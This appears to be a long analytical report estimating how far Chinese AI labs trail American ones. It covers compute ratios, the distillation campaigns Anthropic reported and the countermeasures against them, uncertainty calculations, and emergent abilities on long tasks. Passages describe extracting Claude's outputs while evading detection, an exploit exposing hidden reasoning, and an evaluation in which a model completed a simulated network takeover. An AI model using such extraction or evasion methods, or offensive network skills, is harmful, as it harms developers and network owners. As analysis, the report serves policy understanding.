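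Growth of 50-fold a year is not an extreme assumption, because it combines the fivefold growth of the largest training runs with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for algorithms. If algorithms alone improve 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the compute-implied lead falls to six months and leaves nothing for distillation to explain. ChinaTalk's figures also aren't quite consistent. The nine-month lag is its own correction for models that American companies hold back. If that lag is right and distillation is worth 6.5 months, Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind without distillation, which is longer than their shortage of compute implies.

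The last row uses figures from IFP's August 2026 report on automated AI research, which gives the United States about ten times China's compute and a lead of about eight months. (This ratio compares countries, while the ratio of 16 compares leading labs.) IFP also cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months, for a total of 15. To get 15 months from a ratio of ten, effective compute would have to grow only about sixfold a year, or Chinese labs would have to be less efficient than American ones when they can't copy.

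In another estimate, Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which puts the gap at three to six months. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because his think tank is an IFP affiliate, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

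### What a student model learns from its teacher

In the original technical sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that outsiders can't do this with commercial American models because the companies don't reveal those probabilities. Outsiders instead collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict that text. CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also choose which skills to copy by choosing the questions.

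Copying saves compute because the student model skips most of the search for correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a question it never gets right, but it can immediately imitate a stronger model's worked solution.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much of a model's ability copying can transfer. DeepSeek trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI compares the trained models' scores with R1's.

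| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training data contained about 4 billion tokens. Training the largest student on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of R1's training compute. This excludes the compute Alibaba used to pre-train the student.

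How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of its teacher on MATH but is 22 points behind on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A hundredfold reduction would equal more than 21 months of growth at IFP's implied rate, so a Chinese lab judged on easy maths alone could seem to have made up its entire disadvantage in chips.

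The evidence is weaker for a broad set of abilities. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time; but mini models often do much worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI acknowledges that using fewer tokens or parameters isn't the same as using less compute. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but doesn't close a tenfold one.

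IFP's factor of four fits that guess, but so do many other numbers. At IFP's growth rate, a factor of two corresponds to about three months and a factor of ten to about 11 months.

R1 was also an unusually useful teacher for the Qwen students because its full reasoning is visible, whereas the leading American companies hide most of their models' reasoning. IFP notes that a student much smaller than its teacher gains less from distillation, and the table confirms this. A shortage of chips therefore limits distillation too. An analyst who multiplies a follower's compute by four to account for copying can't assume the multiplier would stay the same if the follower lost half its chips.

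### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the interactions, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Nobody has published an independent count.

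Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers. Five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times, and Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million in three. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

These quantities are large compared with those in the R1 experiments. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Epoch AI's figure of about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax implies roughly 8,000 per exchange. At that rate, the 180 million messages would contain about 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 350 times what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models and almost a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training text. However, a coding assistant often receives the whole conversation again with each request, so the amount of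 distinct text may be far smaller.

The volume of answers shows that Chinese companies thought them worth having, but not how much the companies gained. Lambert expected a negligible effect for DeepSeek, since 150,000 examples are barely enough for a substantial experiment. He thought the data could meaningfully improve post-training for the other two. He compared this data with the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used for Olmo 3, a set that developers could reasonably enlarge tenfold.

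The US government made a more specific accusation in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July. If Moonshot began copying Fable only after its release, the copying could have influenced at most the last few weeks of Kimi K3's training, which is enough time for fine-tuning but not for pre-training a model of that size.

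### Other explanations for the short lag

Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training, and he doubts that anyone can easily express its effect in months. Training on a good teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* acknowledges the same problem, although it favours government action against the practice.

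His other objection is that another model's answers can't replace the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A Chinese lab therefore still has to build the training tasks, run them at scale and pay for the computation, and published Chinese research shows that several labs do this well. R1-Zero is the clearest case, since DeepSeek didn't fine-tune it on anyone's worked solutions before reinforcement learning. If a lab does need examples, it can pay human experts to write them, as American companies do, which is slower and more expensive than querying Claude but doesn't depend on access to an American model.

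These arguments show that Chinese labs could do without distillation, but they are weaker evidence that it saves little, because an unnecessary shortcut can still halve the cost. Fedasiuk also argues that distillation explains less than many people claim. Interconnected, a different newsletter from Lambert's, objected after a visit to most of the leading Chinese labs that commentators were attributing a whole country's progress to copying when Anthropic had accused three companies. By September Anthropic had accused five, including Alibaba, so that objection is now somewhat weaker.

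ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would no longer distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This is rare evidence from a company that stopped copying. He didn't say by how many months it was falling behind, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision.

ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months because distillation is only one part of it. American labs pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks a model practises on during training. Vendors often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later, so a lab that waits can get equal training for less money and spend the difference elsewhere. Ideas and stolen secrets also reach followers. Epoch AI is more sceptical about the benefit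 from ideas, since American labs can read Chinese papers too.

If several of these channels matter, together they account for the same shortfall, which is a factor of four with IFP's inputs. If cheaper data and leaked ideas together supply a factor of two, distillation supplies the remaining factor of two, worth about three months instead of 6.5. Distillation could be worth the full 6.5 months on top of the other channels only if Chinese labs were otherwise less efficient than American ones. That is possible, but we can't tell from the lag, which reflects only the combined effect.

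### A lead that depends on access

A developer keeps the efficiency gain from a new algorithm it finds, but a gain from distillation lasts only while there is a better model to copy. Two developers with the same observed lag can therefore have very different prospects.

Suppose IFP is right about the factor of four and Chinese labs lose all access overnight, with no stored data. They keep their current models, but to improve them they must first make up the factor of four themselves. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, that takes 6.5 months. The lag grows by a month every month until it reaches 13 months, then stays there. Someone who measured it three weeks after the cut-off would find almost no change and might conclude that distillation had never mattered. In practice, the labs have large stores of earlier answers, which would delay the effect further.

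The benefit also shrinks as the follower gets closer, because a model has little to gain from copying one that is no more capable. Zhang gave this as a reason for ByteDance's ban. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports his view, in a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, that copying Claude would let the company keep closing the gap but that "it will be difficult to truly surpass." The Information reported that ByteDance also wanted to avoid angering the White House. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower." Anyone who extends a trend line through Chinese scores until it crosses the American one is assuming that the follower can keep its pace with nobody ahead to copy.

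A model trained by distillation sometimes surpasses the model it learned from. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of its larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus inside the company. A follower can also copy first and then use its own reinforcement learning to go further, particularly in coding, where tests can check the result. Catching up by copying also takes less compute, which leaves more for original research. Overtaking the leader is therefore possible, but it requires advances beyond copying, and a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has less to devote to finding them.

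Chinese labs' dependence on American models also affects what happens when American labs slow down. ChinaTalk considers a case where American labs hold each new model for an extra six months before release. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two sides' best models might hardly change. In that case, it would be wrong to subtract six months from the American lead.

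### Countermeasures in autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, run classifiers that flag extraction attempts, and check any reasoning that users send back to the model. They have also moved to close an exploit, found in August, that had exposed the hidden reasoning to Chinese firms. Anthropic has begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation.

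The published results come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the measures cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, and Hindustan Times reports the company might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so it would mistake a better-disguised distiller for one that has stopped. OpenAI's figure covers only one method of extraction. Estimating the lead requires knowing how much worse the resulting Chinese models are, and neither company has measured that.

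Even if 99 percent of the 180 million messages disappeared, the remaining 1.8 million would still hold about 14 billion tokens at 8,000 per message, over three times the amount in the R1 experiments. The messages would be less valuable without the reasoning. But ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

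Coding is the hardest area to protect from copying. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer has to see the action, even if the reasoning behind it stays hidden. Chinese labs can copy the sequence of actions, check the code by running it, and continue with their own reinforcement learning. Much of the February and September harvesting was aimed at coding, and ChinaTalk judges that Chinese models are closest to American ones in that area. This is consistent with copying being effective, but coding also suits reinforcement learning, so the labs might have done well without copying.

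Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse.

Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with the new restrictions. If so, DeepSeek probably relied on American models more than Anthropic's count of 150,000 exchanges in February suggested. But the projected lag of up to nine months also reflects tighter rules on renting chips. The two restrictions came within weeks of each other, so if the lag does grow this winter, we won't be able to tell from that how much distillation had helped.

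Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from both. IFP's sixteenfold ratio implies a lead of about 12 months once copying ends. At the same growth rate, a 24-month lead would require a ratio of nearly 170, so the American advantage in compute would have to grow about tenfold in addition to copying ending.

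## How wide the range becomes when the parts are combined

Most of the leads calculated so far used a single value for each input, typically a compute ratio of 16 and effective compute growing fifteenfold a year. The fifteenfold growth is the product of training runs growing fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. If both sides' methods are equally efficient, these values give a lead of about 12 months. An analyst can see how wrong that estimate could be by changing the inputs one at a time and then all together.

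### One input at a time

| Change from the base case | Lead in months |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Compute ratio of 5 | 7 |
| Compute ratio of 2 | 3 |
| Algorithms improve 1.8× a year | 15 |
| Algorithms improve 6× a year | 10 |
| Algorithms improve 60× a year | 6 |
| Leader has a hidden threefold efficiency advantage | 17 |
| Follower has a hidden threefold efficiency advantage | 7 |
| Leader alone has a tenfold gain from post-training | 22 |
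| Follower alone has a tenfold gain from post-training | 2 |

The ratio of 5 is close to the AI Futures Project's figure for all chips in each country, and the ratio of 2 is close to its figure for the leading project in each country if China pools its chips. The three rates of algorithmic progress come from published estimates, but the 60× rate measures how fast followers catch up, so it is probably too high for the leader's own progress.

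None of these changes alone puts the follower ahead, but two together can. If the compute ratio is 5 and only the follower has a tenfold post-training gain, the follower leads by three months.

### All inputs together

With every input included, the formula for the lead becomes

lead in months = 12 × [ln(*R*) + ln(*E*) + ln(*P*)] ÷ [ln(*c*) + ln(*a*)]

*R*, *E* and *P* are the leader's compute, efficiency and gains from post-training, each divided by the follower's. *c* is the yearly growth in the compute used for training runs, and *a* is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. In the base case, *E* and *P* are 1, so their logarithms are zero.

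Each input needs a range as well as a middle value. The errors are mostly multiplicative (a chip count might be off by a factor of two, for example), so a convenient assumption is that the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. An error factor of 3 then means a 90 percent chance that the true value is between a third of the middle value and three times it.

| Input | Middle value | Error factor | 90 percent range | Lead if only this input varies | Share of the spread |
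|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio *E* | 1 | 5 | 0.2–5 | 5–19 months | 40% |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency *a* | 3 | 3 | 1–9 | 9–21 months | 20% |
| Compute ratio *R* | 16 | 3 | 5–48 | 7–17 months | 19% |
| Post-training ratio *P* | 1 | 3 | 0.33–3 | 7–17 months | 19% |
| Growth of training runs *c* | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3–7.5 | 11–14 months | 3% |

The middle values for *R*, *c* and *a* come from published estimates, but all five error factors are judgments, so the result is only an illustration. The range for *E* has the most evidence. It is just wide enough to include both the fourfold benefit that IFP attributes to distillation and OpenAI's 4.6-fold advantage over DeepSeek in Mertens and colleagues' full sample. Their separate regression on large models from major developers implies a similar advantage of 4.2-fold. The range for *P* has the least evidence, because nobody outside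 the companies knows which post-training methods only one side has.

The 90 percent range can be worked out without a simulation. The lead exceeds *x* years exactly when the top of the fraction exceeds *x* times the bottom, and the difference between two normal quantities is also normal. The middle values of the top and bottom are ln(16) = 2.77 and ln(15) = 2.71. If the errors are independent, the squares of the logarithms of the error factors add up. That gives a half-width of √(ln(3)² + ln(5)² + ln(3)²) = 2.24 for the top and √(ln(1.5)² + ln(3)²) = 1.17 for the bottom. The ends of the range are the two solutions of

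(2.77 − 2.71*x*)² = 2.24² + (1.17*x*)²

which are 0.19 and 2.3 years. The median lead is therefore 12 months, with a 90 percent range from 2 to 28 months. The calculation also gives about a 2 percent chance that the supposed leader is behind.

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check this. Each row holds a random value for every input. For the compute ratio, that value is e^(ln(16) + *z* × ln(3) ÷ 1.645), where *z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Ten thousand rows are plenty. The percentiles are more reliable than the average, because a row with almost zero growth can give a lead of decades and pull up the average.

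The result also depends on the central estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Using that estimate instead lowers the median lead to between eight and nine months, with a 90 percent range from 2 to 22 months. This range is narrower even though the growth rate is more uncertain, because with faster growth the same error in the ratio changes the lead by fewer months.

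### Better chip counts would barely help

If analysts knew that the compute ratio was exactly 16, the 90 percent range for the lead would narrow only from 2–28 months to 4–27. Knowing the two sides' relative efficiency would narrow it more, to 5–25 months, and knowing how fast algorithms improve would narrow it to 2–23. Analysts have the best data on chips, but most of the uncertainty about the lead comes from other factors.

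The ranking depends on the error factors, so a different judgment about them would change it. The factor of 5 for efficiency may be too small for comparing two individual models. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between a company's models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, and a 186-fold gap on a competition maths benchmark. If flagship models varied by the 41-fold figure, chance alone could make one side's model up to 29 times as efficient as the other's (the 90 percent range), equivalent to 15 months in either direction, even if the two developers were equally good on average. Flagships probably vary less, because the data include many small and specialised models, and developers can choose which of their models to promote as flagships.

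### Errors that move together

The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but some of them are probably related. If developers with more compute also tend to find better methods, as Epoch AI argues, a higher compute ratio should come with a higher efficiency ratio. A correlation of 0.5 between the two widens the range to 1–29 months. But knowledge also spills over to followers, and a follower that is further behind has more to copy, which could make the correlation negative. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the range to 4–26 months.

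The two growth rates are also linked, because the largest efficiency gains Gundlach and colleagues found increase with the size of the training run. In the data they cite, notable runs grew 4.1-fold a year. If that growth slowed, algorithmic efficiency would also grow more slowly. In the extreme case where the two rates are perfectly correlated, the top of the range rises from 28 to 33 months.

The method of estimation can have the opposite effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, in terms of the time it takes a skilled person. It calculates

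growth of efficiency = (growth of task length ÷ effect of compute on task length) − growth of compute

where each growth rate is in logarithms. The result is 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9× to 37×. If the data overstate the growth of compute, this method understates the growth of efficiency by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the bottom of the formula for the lead. With perfect cancellation, the range becomes 2–24 months. An analyst loses this benefit by taking the growth of efficiency from this study and the growth of compute from another. The effect of compute on task length is also uncertain, because the estimate relies on just two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

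### When growth isn't steady

The formula also assumes that effective compute has grown at a constant rate throughout the lead. If the leader's growth rose six months ago from 15-fold to 50-fold a year, a ratio of 16 would mean a lead of just under 10 months instead of 12. If growth fell to fivefold a year at that point, the lead would be about 15 months.

Such changes are hard to detect in existing data. In their 2024 study of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their formula. They chose one with steady exponential growth, but versions with different scaling behaviour, including one in which that behaviour changed over time, predicted unseen results almost as well.

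Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress (the part available to every developer) cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year, which is close to the base case. But they estimate that the whole gain came by early 2024, with none after that. They excluded reasoning models, so their data may miss some of the later progress, and their estimates are too imprecise to prove that progress stopped. Still, an analyst who assumed 3.5× a year for the later period could have greatly overestimated shared progress.

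The largest training runs have also grown faster than the world's stock of AI computing power, at about fivefold a year compared with 3.3-fold. Runs can outgrow the stock for a while if developers use more of their chips for each run or train for longer, but not forever. If runs grew only as fast as the stock, the lead in the base case would rise from 12 months to between 14 and 15 months.

The ratio of 16 has a related problem, since it compares the compute available to the leading labs rather than the size of their runs. OpenAI put 9.6 percent of its compute spending into final runs, and MiniMax put in 22.6 percent. If those shares were typical of labs in their countries, the ratio between runs would be about 7, and the lead would be between eight and nine months.

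### Rare large jumps

A normal distribution makes large surprises very unlikely, but reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute. If only the follower had an advance of that size, its chance of being ahead would be about 35 percent, compared with about 1 percent if neither side had a post-training advantage. According to Qian, many people still suspect China has a secret advantage, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown its models behind. The calculation suggests the advantage would have to be worth about a tenfold increase in compute to make a Chinese lead plausible.

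An analyst can include such jumps by replacing the normal distribution for *P*. Suppose there is a one-in-twelve chance that only one side has a tenfold gain, with either side equally likely to have it, and that otherwise there is no difference between them. This new distribution has about the same variance as the original. The 90 percent range for the lead stays at 2–28 months because the other inputs are so uncertain that the jumps barely affect it.

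Jumps matter much more in a narrower estimate. If someone predicts a lag of seven months with a 90 percent range from four to ten, the chance of a ten-month shift towards the follower is less than one in ten million under a normal distribution. Yet one side recently had an advance worth about ten months of progress to itself for four months, between OpenAI's release of a reasoning model and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

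### What an observed lag adds

The calculation gives a 20 percent chance that the lead is seven months or less, seven months being the average lag that Epoch AI measured up to December 2025. The five-month difference between seven and 12 months is therefore well within the error and can be explained without distillation.

The observed lag is also a better estimate than the one built from chips. Suppose its 90 percent range is four to ten months, a judgment based on most of the readings from 2026. If the two estimates are independent and roughly normal, an analyst should weight each by one over the square of its range's width. The widths are six and 26 months, so the estimate from chips gets only 5 percent of the weight. The combined lead is about seven months, with a range of four to ten, which is almost the same as the estimate from the observed lag alone.

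But that is the lag between released models. ChinaTalk puts the correction for delayed releases at two months. If the correction could be anywhere from zero to four months, the lead in finished models is about nine months, with a range from 6 to 13. This range still leaves out any progress either side has made since its last release. More benchmarks would measure the released models more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal that progress.

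An analyst also can't tell from the observed lag which inputs are right, because different combinations of compute and efficiency produce the same seven-month lag. To predict the effect of a change in chip supply or access to American models, the analyst still needs separate estimates of compute and efficiency, with all their uncertainty.

### Why the published figures agree

Published estimates of the lead span a much narrower range than 2 to 28 months. Most recent figures for China are between three and nine months. This could mean that analysts know more than the calculation assumes, or that they rely on the same data and assumptions.

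Some of the estimates agree because they repeat the same result. 80,000 Hours gives a compute ratio of 16 and a lag of six and a half months, the same figures that ChinaTalk attributes to IFP. NDTV's lag of four to seven months comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and the three to six months in Tom's Hardware comes from Mozilla. A reader who counted each article as a separate estimate would count some results twice.

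Even separate studies can share errors. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s* months, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

typical error of the average = *s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

The average of eight independent estimates, each with a typical error of three months, would be off by about one month. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.7, the average would be off by 2.6 months. The estimates would differ from one another by only about 1.6 months, so they would look more accurate than they are.

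Shared weaknesses are probably the biggest problem for estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency. The studies that Epoch AI lists mostly have central estimates between 3× and 20× a year, but their intervals run from about 1.1× to 300×. Different approaches all find fast progress, which Epoch AI doubts is a coincidence, and progress in image recognition is fast too. This is reasonable evidence for a rate of several times a year. However, the studies all rely on existing models, often with undisclosed or uncertain training compute, and almost none allow for gains that depend on scale. Ho and colleagues, for instance, had too little data to test for such gains in their 2025 benchmark study. Estimates can also match when one has much less evidence behind it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts progress in post-training at 3× a year, the same as the best-known estimate for pre-training,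 but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for its figure.

The observed lags are more independent of one another. American and British government testers and Epoch AI used different sets of tests, and all found a gap of months rather than years, so they are probably right about that. Their agreement doesn't establish whether the gap is five months or nine, because the choice of benchmarks alone can change the result by several months.

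Estimates can also agree on the lead in months but disagree about its causes. In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China would trail by three to six months through 2028, even with a compute ratio of only 1.5 to 2 between the leading projects. 80,000 Hours uses a ratio of 16, which at the same growth rate implies four times the lead that a ratio of 2 does. The two comparisons concern different dates and different ways of organising China's chips, and 80,000 Hours offsets much of the difference by accounting for distillation. Both estimates come to about six months, but this agreement is not evidence that either compute ratio is right.

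## Why steady growth in effective compute can bring abrupt changes in ability

Even an analyst who knew that the lead was exactly six months wouldn't know what the leader could do that the follower couldn't. Effective compute affects ability through a chain of steps, and ability can stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply even when effective compute grows smoothly.

### From compute to a finished task

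More compute first lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. If a developer divides its compute well between parameters and data, the scaling law given earlier simplifies to

loss = *E* + *k* ÷ *C*^*γ*

where *C* is compute, *E* is the loss that remains at any scale, and *k* and *γ* are constants. At the slope Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, fifteenfold growth in effective compute removes about 22 percent of the reducible loss every year, without jumps. This smooth curve describes well-tuned runs only. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings.

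Lower loss makes each step of a task more likely to succeed. When only one token is right, the model's chance of choosing it is e^(−loss). This chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's benchmark score rises with its capability along a similar curve.

A long task succeeds only if every step does. If each of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*, then

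chance of finishing = *p*^*t*

A model that is 90 percent reliable per step finishes a 32-step task about 3 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable per step finishes it about 72 percent of the time.

The table shows when this would happen if success on one step rose as steeply as ARC-AGI scores, which go from 20 to 80 percent over 13 ECI points, and if the ECI rose 14 points a year.

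| Month | Success on one step | Success on a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 67% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 90% | 3% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 45% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 84% |
| 18 | 99.9% | 96% |

On these assumptions, the rise from 3 to 72 percent takes about ten months. With a slope as flat as WeirdML's, it would take 26 months. Making a long task even longer mostly delays the rise, by about three months for each doubling of the number of steps in the table's example, and hardly makes it steeper. The rise looks sudden mainly because it follows a long period near zero and because developers release models months apart.

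### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that they are equally hard, and that one mistake ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same assumptions to calculate the length of task that a model completes half the time:

length in steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

This gives about 7 steps at 90 percent reliability, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes the achievable task ten times longer.

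They then tested real models. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, and in every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. Most of the models got the first step almost perfectly right, but even for the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Part of the reason is that errors lead to more errors. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

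Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps models could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the models succeeded half the time at those lengths, the formula gives 99.97 percent reliability per step for GPT-5 and 99.84 percent for Claude, a difference that would be hard to detect in a test of single steps.

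Models can also catch their own mistakes. If a model repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do damage, its reliability per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right at the first attempt finishes the 32-step task 3 percent of the time if it repairs none of its errors, 19 percent if it repairs half, and 72 percent if it repairs nine-tenths. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right at the first attempt and repairs none of its errors also finishes 72 percent of the time. So a developer can sharply improve a model's performance on long tasks by teaching it to check its work, even if its first attempts don't improve.

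The jump can be even larger when a model is much less reliable on one step than on the others. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a model that is consistently wrong on one step almost never completes the whole task, even if it takes a majority vote among several attempts. Suppose a model does 31 steps with 99.9 percent reliability each and one step with 3 percent. It completes the task about 3 percent of the time, as does a model with 90 percent reliability on all 32 steps. But if the developer raises the weak step to 99.9 percent, the first model completes the task 97 percent of the time. An outsider who sees only the 3 percent completion rate can't tell which kind of model it is.

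### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP.

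Another of their cases shows that even developers can badly misjudge a threshold. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even when trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a major change of design.

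Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero if only an exact match counts. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was steady. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and his colleagues also created an "emergent" ability in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model got every image in a set right.

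This is convincing for arithmetic but doesn't settle the general question. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. They found that loss improved while scores were still at chance, but this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes the measure of emergence used in part of the BIG-Bench analysis. If four successive models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the measure would fall below its cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

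Some thresholds remain even when researchers use gradual measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On four of the tests, including MMLU and a set of maths word problems, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a Chinese exam, the same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers.

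Chance may also affect whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, varying the random seed, and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. If frontier models behave like this, two developers with equal compute and identical methods could end up on opposite sides of a threshold by chance.

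Even without jumps, scores on particular tasks are hard to predict from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale or rose abruptly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason, which is that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute for about 90 percent of questions. Once the researchers compared the right answer with the wrong options, the correlation was strong for only 40 percent.

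Training data also affect when a model crosses a threshold. The match between loss and ability in Du and colleagues' experiment holds for models trained on the same data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that models trained with equal compute on different data score differently on the same tasks. American and Chinese developers don't train on the same data, so their models could have equal effective compute and still cross a given threshold at different times.

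### When partial success is worth little

A gradual measure can give early warning by showing that a model is improving before it can complete a task, but it doesn't change what the model can do. An attacker who needs 32 steps to take over a network and completes 31 has not taken it over. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a jump in ability is an illusion depends partly on what the score means for mastery of the real task.

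The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network shows how a moderate improvement can bring a new ability. The institute estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22, an increase of less than 40 percent. Yet Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack and take over the network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

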